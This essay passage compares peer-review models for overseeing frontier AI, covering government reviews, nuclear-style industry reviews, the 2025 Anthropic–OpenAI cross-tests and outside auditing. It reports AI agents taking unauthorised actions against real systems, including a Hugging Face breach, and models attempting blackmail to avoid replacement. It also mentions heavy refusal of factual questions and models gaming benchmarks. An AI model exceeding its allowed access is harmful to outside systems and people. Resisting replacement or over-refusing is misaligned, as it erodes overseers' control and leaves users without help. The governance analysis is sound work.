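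As of December 2026, no government was publicly known to have let other governments review its oversight of frontier AI.

### Are there enough peers?

Strictly speaking, a peer of the US government would be another government that oversees companies comparable to OpenAI and Anthropic, and only China comes close. In foreign aid, by contrast, Iannantuoni and colleagues counted five major donors, so the secretariat can usually find one large donor to help examine another.

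*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what other governments have done. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market, a rule-maker or a negotiator. The EU is one of the twenty. France and Canada are borderline cases because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models, but these fall below the computing-power threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, according to outside estimates.

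The researchers sorted each jurisdiction's rules into four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven had provisions in all four areas, and only five had more than one in each. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

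Whether these governments count as peers therefore depends on the question, but on incident reporting they clearly do. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found several gaps in how California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act handle incidents. Neither law requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their twenty jurisdictions. Officials in Sacramento, Brussels and Nairobi are working on the same problem, and they can give useful advice on it even if no frontier developer is based in their jurisdiction.

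A government qualifies as a peer on testing if its staff have tested advanced models, and a few governments meet that standard. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested such models for years, although the companies that own them are mostly American. Almost no government qualifies on the hardest decision, whether to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, because hardly any has had both the power and the occasion to make it. Examiners could still check whether the reviewed government has settled who would make that decision and what evidence that person would see.

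I worry more about dependence than numbers. Governments without frontier developers bear the risks of models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax, as Schwab and colleagues put it. That gives them a reason to be demanding. But their institutes need goodwill from American companies and officials to see new models early, and many of these governments rely on the United States for defence. Terman and Voeten's results suggest that such governments would be lenient with American officials in a public session.

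The United States would also have to agree to take part. Schwab and colleagues summarise the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. Peer review is less demanding than a treaty because the reviewed government can reject every recommendation, but the United States would still have to let foreign officials ask difficult questions in Washington.

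### The institute network as a host

If a group of governments wanted to start reviewing one another, many of the examiners could come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. These governments already have staff who understand how tests of AI models work and where the tests go wrong.

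They also share problems that outsiders would struggle to assess. In July 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its own tests. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. The same could happen at any institute that tests agents. Experts from Singapore or Japan would be well placed to ask how the British team had isolated its tests and how quickly someone intervened, and would probably learn something for their own work.

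The network has a weakness as a host, because its natural examiners are technical staff and much of what needs reviewing happens elsewhere in government. For example, an institute may promptly report a serious flaw in a model, and a minister's office may then lose the report. The aid committee's practice of taking two officials from each examining government would help, since one could come from the institute and the other from a ministry or regulator.

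The network's membership also creates a conflict of interest. France belongs both in its own right and as part of the EU, so under the aid committee's rule it should not examine the EU.

The reviews would also need a permanent secretariat, which shouldn't be provided by institutes that are themselves under review. The OECD is the obvious candidate because it has decades of experience with peer review and already runs the HAIP reporting framework. Singapore and Kenya are not OECD members, but they could still take part. Thailand joined the Australian review as an observer, and an AI review could give non-members a full role. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument for using an existing institution from researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, who expect serious global coordination on AI only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

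### Reviewing secret work

Examiners of AI safety practices come from governments with AI industries of their own, and the files they see may explain how to get past a model's safeguards or how a company trained it. Examiners of an aid programme rarely see anything dangerous. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier developers' technology. They propose that only national regulators deal with developers, and that the international body examine only the regulators.

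When governments review each other, examiners can also judge largely from documents whether the oversight worked. These documents reveal little about the model and would not help an attacker make a weapon. They include the agreement that gave the institute access, the dates testing began and ended, the list of people who received the results, and the record of any decision that followed.

If an institute cleared a model that later caused harm, the examiners may need to see the tests themselves to judge whether the work was competent. One or two examiners with security clearance could read the results on the institute's premises and take no copies. The published report could then say that the tests missed a known method of attack without describing the method. If a government still refused access, the report should state what the government withheld and which questions the examiners could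 not answer as a result. Otherwise officials could block any finding they disliked by keeping the evidence secret.

Secrecy does the most damage in the plenary. Examiners may have seen enough to be confident in a criticism, but the other members have not, and they may be unwilling to back it if the member under review denies it. The examiners would have to earn the other members' trust, which is another reason to choose them by rules that everyone accepts.

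### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, the network's ten members have agreed to review one another, and it is country A's turn. Country A hosts no frontier developer, but it has an institute that tests foreign models and a law that requires companies to report serious AI incidents.

The secretariat first works out which governments could serve as examiners. It applies four rules in order:

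| Rule | Members left | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot examine itself | 9 | 36 |
| The two governments that examined A last time sit out | 7 | 21 |
| The government that A itself examined most recently sits out, so that the two cannot trade favours | 6 | 15 |
| At least one examiner must have tested frontier models, and only two of the six have | 6 | 9 |

A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the first three figures. For the last, the secretariat removes the pairs that lack a qualified tester. The four inexperienced members can form six such pairs, which leaves 15 − 6 = 9.

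Nine pairs are enough for the secretariat to draw one by lot, but each of the two experienced members appears in five of them, while each of the other four members appears in only two. If one of the experienced members also had to drop out, for example because of a commercial dispute with A, only four pairs would remain, all including the other experienced member. The supply of examiners therefore depends far more on how many governments have tested frontier models than on how many have joined.

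The number of members with the necessary experience affects how often reviews can take place. Aid reviews were annual at first, according to Iannantuoni and colleagues, but the OECD (2026) now reviews each member every five to six years, which would be too slow for AI. Reviewing ten members every two years would mean five reviews a year. If only two or three members had the necessary experience, each would have to help with about two reviews a year on top of its own work.

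Suppose that B, which has tested frontier models, and C, which has not, are chosen by lot as the examiners. A's self-report describes its institute as fast and well connected. The examiners ask for a list of every major model that became available in A during the previous year. They choose four of the 12 models listed, including one that the institute never tested, although A would have preferred to show them two others.

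The files show that the institute tested one model before its release and found no serious problem. It tested a second in time and reported a weakness, which the developer fixed. It also found a weakness in the third before release, but the email to the ministry went to an official who had changed jobs, and nobody read it for 19 days. It never tested the fourth because the developer refused access and A had no legal power to insist.

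The secretariat drafts one recommendation that the ministry name a duty officer and a deputy to receive test results, and another that A's parliament consider giving the institute a right of access. At the plenary, A accepts the first recommendation. It notes the second and explains publicly that it fears developers would stop selling their models in so small a market. Other members may well have the same fear. A review can reveal this problem, but A cannot solve it alone, because a developer can abandon one small market far more easily than ten at once.

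### The United States and China

China does not belong to the institute network, so the network could review the oversight of American developers but not that of their Chinese competitors. This would strengthen the case of anyone in Washington who argued against taking part.

The United States and China have their own channel for discussing AI. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an arrangement for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The two governments planned another exchange by November. By December, there was no public sign that either had agreed to let the other examine how it oversees its developers.

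A channel for incidents is a modest start, but it is close to something the UN AI Advisory Body recommended in its interim report. Its members pointed to how countries reassure one another about nuclear safety by sharing information through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China could try something similar without giving each other access to any laboratory. Each government could describe one past incident, including how officials heard about it, how long that took and what they did, and then answer the other's questions. Each would learn how the other's officials work and whom to call in an emergency.

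This would be hard to turn into a proper peer review with only two participants. No third party could write the report, and rules for choosing examiners would not help because each government would have only one possible examiner. Each would also know that the other would review it in turn, so the two might go easy on each other or, if relations soured, retaliate. Including a few other countries would ease these problems. Singapore would be a natural first choice because it belongs to the network and has working relations with both governments.

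## Developers reviewing developers

American nuclear power companies have reviewed one another's plants since the early 1980s, which makes them an obvious model for AI developers. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to set its own safety standards and evaluate how well each plant met them. The companies fund INPO, and their executives sit on its board.

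### How nuclear operators review one another

INPO evaluates every American plant about once every two years. A team of around 20 people spends roughly two weeks on site. Many are INPO staff, and the others are peers on loan from other power companies, such as shift managers or maintenance supervisors. They watch crews in the control room and the simulator, follow repair jobs, read records and interview staff. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check whether a plant follows regulations, while INPO compares it with the best practice in the industry, so a plant can meet every regulation and still do badly in an INPO evaluation.

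The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for seriously deficient. The company receives the full report, which NRC staff can read but the public can't. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against a campaign group that wanted the NRC to release other safety reports that INPO had given the agency voluntarily. The industry defends the secrecy by arguing that engineers will admit a mistake to a colleague from another plant only if they don't expect it to be reported in a newspaper.

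Operators around the world belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. WANO's reviews are also confidential and work in much the same way, except that the peers usually come from several countries. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO moved from a review every six years to one every four and widened the scope. Its teams had concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to design, so they were unlikely to ask whether a sea wall was high enough. They now look at some aspects of design and at preparations for a severe accident.

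American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. The average reactor produced less than 60% of its potential output in 1980 and has produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Plants that seldom shut down unexpectedly tend to be well run, but output is only an indirect measure of safety. INPO was also not the only reason for the improvement, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and power companies had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running.

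### What gives the ratings force

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it uses embarrassment instead. Once a year the chief executives met in private, and INPO's president showed them the latest ratings with each company's name attached. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among the people whose opinion he cared about most, all of whom understood the ratings.

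A poor rating also costs a plant's owners money. The owners of American plants insure their property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because the policyholders own the insurer, they pay for one another's accidents and have a reason to want honest ratings.

Even so, a determined chief executive could ignore INPO for years. Its evaluators repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that their recovery plan was inadequate and that corporate management was at fault. The company's two most senior executives left within weeks. INPO had known about the problems first, but the company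 took its advice much more seriously once it needed the regulator's permission to restart the plant.

AI developers have no mutual insurer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He does not expect the market to create it unless governments require developers to buy this cover.

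A well-known drawback of insurance is that an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout thinks insurers can outweigh this effect by monitoring their customers and charging careless ones more. He also lists cases in which insurers failed because they underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research. The hardest part of his plan would be setting the premium. Nuclear insurers have decades of records from similar plants, while an insurer of frontier developers would have only a few customers and almost no history of large claims. A peer review might give that insurer some of the best information available.

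### How far the nuclear model fits AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that industry bodies can do important safety work in AI because developers have the necessary expertise and money. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators. They chose these industries because safety is paramount in both and consortia have been key to improving it. Because both cases are successes, they don't show how often such bodies fail. Testing the argument fairly requires checking whether the conditions that helped nuclear operators and airlines also exist in AI.

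Competition is the most obvious difference. Many American power companies were regional monopolies when INPO began, so a company lost nothing by helping its neighbour. Some now compete in wholesale markets, but the electricity they sell is the same, whereas AI developers compete on the quality of their models. RAND, an American research organisation, studied seven US security compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, and concluded that competitive pressure raises questions about whether self-regulation is adequate for frontier AI.

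Airlines compete fiercely for passengers but still cooperate on safety. Since the late 1990s, US airlines have worked with manufacturers, unions and the government in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which analyses the causes of accidents and agrees on remedies. The team reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% in its first ten years. Airlines also pool flight data through a non-profit organisation that removes the companies' names, so that no airline can use the data against another. Competitors can therefore cooperate on safety if a neutral party handles the information. But airlines buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and a safer landing procedure doesn't help anyone design a better aeroplane. In AI, knowledge about safety overlaps much more with knowledge about building models.

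Nuclear operators also share an interest in preventing accidents, partly because of federal law. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owner of every other American reactor must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. No such law applies to AI, and a serious failure at one developer might even send customers to its rivals.

Regulation does spread the consequences to other developers, however. OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, and in November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for binding safety rules and a new regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the rules would cover every frontier AI company operating in the country and carry significant penalties. Anthropic and Google would face new obligations after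 an incident they had no part in. If more governments respond this way, developers will have a stronger reason to care about one another's mistakes. But Australia has yet to publish a draft law, and a company expecting an advantage from its next model may give little thought to future regulation.

Another condition is that reviewers know what good practice looks like. An experienced shift manager can recognise a badly run control room even at an unfamiliar plant. AI reviewers may find this harder. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It notes common objections to the comparison, including that experts disagree about AI's risks and that AI development is fast and hard to predict. Two competent engineers might therefore disagree about whether a developer monitors its agents well enough, and the methods they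 prefer may be obsolete in a year. Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful even where the two fields differ, because we also learn from seeing why a nuclear policy would fail in AI. Developers could sensibly copy the way INPO forms its teams, but they should probably not adopt a single overall rating until examiners who work separately reach similar conclusions.

### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

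The closest thing to a peer review between frontier developers took place in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models. They published their results on the same day in August. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models and accessed the other's models through the interface that paying customers use. Each also relaxed some of its own safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters on dangerous requests, so the other could see how the model itself behaved.

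| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattering users, helping with harmful requests, acting to avoid being shut down, undermining human oversight | Putting the developer's instructions before the user's, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, inventing facts, scheming |
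| Better results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall | Claude was good at following the right instructions when they conflicted |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons | Claude resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards less well than o3, and refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy |

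Anthropic found that its own models and OpenAI's would sometimes try to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being replaced. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer more often than OpenAI's reasoning models did, but seldom gave a false answer. The reasoning models got more of the questions wrong.

These scores are now only of historical interest. Both companies had released newer models by the day they published the results, and several generations have followed. The testers had also relaxed some of the safeguards, so the scores did not reflect what ordinary users would see.

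The exercise showed that two rivals could agree on access and publish unflattering results about each other. It also showed each company where its tests were weak, because the other's tests covered different problems. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a second round or extended the exercise to other developers.

The exercise left out most of what a review of safety practices should cover. Neither company examined whether the other kept to its safety framework, who approved its releases or how it handled incidents, and neither tested the other's unreleased models. The exercise would not have answered any of the four questions about the Seoul commitments set out earlier, which all require internal documents. These omissions look more serious since the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents carried out during one of OpenAI's own safety tests. Testing a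 released model from outside could hardly have revealed how well the company isolated its agents.

There was also little to stop either company from being unfair. Each chose the tests and decided which results to emphasise, and each stood to gain customers if its rival looked careless. But both reports were restrained, and Anthropic compared one of OpenAI's models favourably with its own. Simultaneous publication probably helped, since neither side could answer a harsh report with a harsher one, but it may also have made both gentler than they should have been.

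A neutral body could reduce the temptation by choosing the tests, running the same ones on both companies' models and publishing all the results. The company under review should be able to add a written reply but not remove findings. Peers would still help interpret the results, because they know which failures are easy to fix and which are signs of a deeper problem.

### Keeping trade secrets

A review of practices would bring a competitor's employees much closer to valuable information. Records of a safety test may show what an unreleased model can do, how the company trained it and when it plans to sell it. Relations between the companies can also be poor. Shortly before the 2025 results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude and accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service, which prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products. Anthropic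 said it would still provide access for safety evaluations, Wired reported.

Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem, because they must study each other's business while they are still competitors. They often use a "clean team", a small group that can read the sensitive files but can't take part in commercial decisions. A review of AI developers could work the same way. The secretariat's staff would read anything about training methods or future products. Engineers from rival companies would see only what they need to judge a safety practice, such as incident logs with the model's technical details removed. They would also agree not to work on a competing product in the same area for some months afterwards.

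This last rule would be hard for developers to follow, because the engineers best able to examine a rival are often the ones their own company can least spare. Developers could lend people from incident response, security and internal audit instead of people who train models. Many of the questions concern how an organisation behaves, so someone who has never designed a training run can answer them.

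### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, could organise such reviews. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. INPO does something similar when it tells every plant about a problem that one of them has discovered.

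The Forum does not send anyone to examine its members' practices, however, and it has no system for rating them. Reviews would change the Forum's character considerably. A company risks little by joining a group that shares warnings, but it would have to give a reviewing body the authority to say that it had broken a promise.

Competition law is a common objection to closer cooperation of any kind. Developers would break the law in most countries if they used safety meetings to agree on prices or to keep a smaller rival out of the market. The legality of agreeing to delay new models is less clear. A delay might prevent an accident, but it also limits what customers can buy, and a court might not accept safety as a justification.

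The simplest precaution is to keep the examiners' findings separate from the company's decisions. Examiners could report that a developer had not completed its tests, and the developer would then decide alone whether to postpone the release. Competition lawyers should attend the meetings and keep discussions away from prices, customers and launch dates. American companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the department told an electricity industry research institute under this procedure that it had no plans to challenge a scheme for sharing cybersecurity information.

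In *AI #188*, the commentator thezvi took the accord President Trump presented in September 2026 as permission for the developers to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord may well have reassured them about the administration's attitude, but it is voluntary and doesn't change competition law. Private companies or state attorneys general can still bring their own cases.

### Plans for a standards body

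Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that supervises them under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

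Hassabis wants the body to develop tests that developers haven't seen, so that they cannot train their models to pass them. At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before its release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before a company could sell it in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

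Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported that supporters of the idea included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. There was less agreement on the details. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release from the agency's first day. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body he proposed would be working before the end of the year.

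The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement among themselves first, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site that relays a report by The Information. The three companies provisionally named their project the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

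The same article describes four planned tasks. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to do all the work needed.

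The third task could be the most useful for peer review, because SAFA could replace vague commitments with wording that examiners can apply. But the companies would be writing the rules for themselves, so they could also settle every ambiguity in their own favour.

Without government oversight, SAFA would also lack much of what makes FINRA effective. The law requires most American brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the industry. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers remain unspecified. A developer that disliked a decision could presumably leave. In July, when a role for government still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*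 warned that whether such a body could work would depend on how it was designed.

Smaller developers have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He objected to who would write the rules, though he did not dispute that AI needs them. Large companies can afford tests whose cost might ruin a small one. Hassabis's plan meets part of this objection by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a place on the board. The three companies had not decided who could join SAFA. They didn't expect its first assessments to cover Meta or most open-source developers, although its standards could apply to them later.

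Meta's absence would be a serious weakness. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation that doesn't solve the problem.

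By early December 2026 the companies had not publicly announced SAFA's launch, although their target date had not yet passed. The White House accord was moving faster. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that its signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. On 1 December, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reported a plan for annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards. Auditors, board committees and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could produce evidence that a peer review would need.

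### Who would examine whom

If SAFA or the Frontier Model Forum did organise peer reviews, it would struggle to find impartial examiners. About two dozen companies operate reactors in the United States, so INPO can borrow staff from a company that has little at stake in the result. Frontier developers are few, and many own parts of one another. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. Of the five other companies that had joined the Forum by 2024, only OpenAI and Meta could examine Anthropic if its investors were excluded. Meta's chief executive opposes the whole approach, and OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor.

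The three companies behind SAFA would have even less choice of reviewer. If Google and Anthropic could not examine each other, OpenAI would have to examine both and only they could examine OpenAI, so each company would soon be reviewing its own recent reviewer.

American accounting firms had a similar arrangement until the early 2000s. The large firms that audited public companies reviewed one another's quality controls, and for about 25 years none of the largest failed a review. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review weeks after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose misleading accounts Andersen had approved. In 2002 Congress created a board with its own staff to take over inspecting the auditors of public companies. The large accounting firms resembled AI developers more closely than power companies do, because they were few, competed for the same clients and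 took turns reviewing one another.

INPO reduces this risk by having its own employees lead the evaluations and by borrowing individual specialists instead of asking one company to judge another. A body for AI should do the same, let its permanent staff decide the findings, and keep the borrowed engineers in a minority drawn from at least two companies. Cloud providers, cybersecurity firms and developers of smaller models could supply people who know how to investigate an incident or control access to a dangerous system. These people would be easier to find and have less to gain or lose from the result, though they would not be peers in every respect.

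The body should also reread its old reports after every serious incident and publish what its examiners missed. If the accounting firms had done this, they might have noticed that their reviews were lenient well before Enron. This practice would also discourage examiners from exaggerating their criticism of a rival, since the record would show who had repeatedly raised alarms that later evidence did not support.

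AI developers should depart furthest from INPO's model by publishing the findings of their reviews. INPO's secrecy is tolerable because NRC inspectors work at every American nuclear plant and can order a shutdown. Frontier developers in the United States have no regulator with comparable access, so a confidential rating would leave the public dependent on the companies' word. Examiners could publish which commitments a developer had broken while withholding security details and staff names. Engineers might speak less freely as a result, but the public would have little reason to trust a review that nobody outside the industry had seen.

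## Outside assessors and mixed panels

An outside assessor, such as an auditing firm or a non-profit evaluation group, does not sell a rival model and does not have to worry that the developer will review it next year. How independent it is from the developer still depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who decides what it may see and who controls publication. If the developer controls all four, the assessor is in effect a hired consultant, even if it feels independent.

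### The Global Network Initiative

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights organisations, academics and investors. American internet companies had helped the Chinese authorities censor the web, and Yahoo had handed over data about a journalist, Shi Tao, whom a court then sentenced to ten years in prison. Members promise to follow principles on free expression and privacy when a government orders them to remove content or reveal a user's data.

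Every few years, an assessor checks whether each company applies the principles. The company picks the assessor from a list approved by the GNI's board and pays for the assessment. The assessor interviews staff, reads internal policies and studies how the company handled particular government demands. It then reports to the board, where companies hold about half the seats and civil society organisations, academics and investors share the rest. The board questions the company and votes on whether it is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles, with improvement over time.

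A company can choose an agreeable assessor under this system, but it must still defend the report to human rights groups that know the subject well. Those groups learn far more than they could from outside, and in exchange they agree to keep what they learn confidential. The public gets only a summary, which often describes cases without naming the company. A board member who thinks a company has behaved badly can therefore vote against it but can't explain why publicly.

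No company failed any of the first three rounds. The board approved the three founders in 2014, five companies in 2016 and eleven in 2020, by which time telecoms operators such as Orange and Vodafone had joined. All of them may have deserved approval, but few companies would fail a standard of "good-faith efforts", and two examiners could easily disagree about whether a company had met it.

Secrecy laws caused a bigger problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member of the GNI, left in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. It no longer believed the companies could speak freely about their own systems when the government could order them to keep quiet. Yahoo was a later example. In July 2016, the GNI announced that Yahoo was among the five companies making good-faith efforts. Three months later, journalists revealed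 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming emails for American intelligence.

New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also left the GNI in 2016, complaining of weak standards and its dependence on company money. Amnesty International took part in the talks that led to the GNI but never joined.

A similar board for AI could correct some of this by assigning the assessor itself, collecting the fees from all members and publishing how each group of members voted. Secrecy would be harder to deal with, because frontier developers also work for defence and intelligence agencies. The assessor should at least list the subjects a company refused to discuss.

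### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system built around professional auditors. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" and the evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information for both tasks.

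The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people who deliberately misuse an AI system, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the system itself
- theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it, as the Hugging Face breach illustrated six months later.

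Since audits differ in how much they can establish, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less of it on trust and assess risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

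If a developer claims that its agents cannot reach the internet during tests, an AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's description of the barrier and test one agent. At AAL-2, the auditor might also search the logs and interview the engineers who run the tests. An AAL-4 auditor would have to know that the logs were complete and unaltered. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if both goals are met, the public will have to assume that developers are not lying to their auditors.

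Audit findings would also expire. A conclusion about a model may be out of date within days if the developer changes the software around the model, so each report would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer apply. Few peer reviews by governments have such a rule, and AI reviews need it more than foreign aid reviews do.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the body that Congress created after Enron oversees accounting firms. Company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while the public might see only a redacted version. The proposal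 is less definite about how to pay auditors, and calls for urgent work on ways to make them less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might be paid to do so, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This gives them an interest in a larger market for audits, but they also know best what developers currently withhold.

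Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because developers rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about risk. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may simply have learned in training to do well on benchmarks. An auditor's verdict would therefore rest on private judgement, which other scientists could not check or improve.

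This is a strong objection to auditors certifying that a model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to auditors checking whether a company ran the test it promised, or who read the result. Auditors can already answer such questions, and peer reviewers would ask many of the same ones.

### What assessors get today

Most outside assessments in 2026 fell well short of this design. Huo reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment accordingly. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

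Publication terms varied from one assessment to the next, even for the same assessor and developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) noted alongside the results that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. A month earlier, METR had been able to publish its finding that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one.

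METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But a company could drop out without METR announcing it. This probably helped persuade the four competitors to take part, but it also means that readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of its judgement calls.

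### Review after the Hugging Face breach

Outside assessors can investigate incidents after they happen, as METR did with the July breach. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor, and researchers from another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, to examine its internal records. CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. The two groups published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

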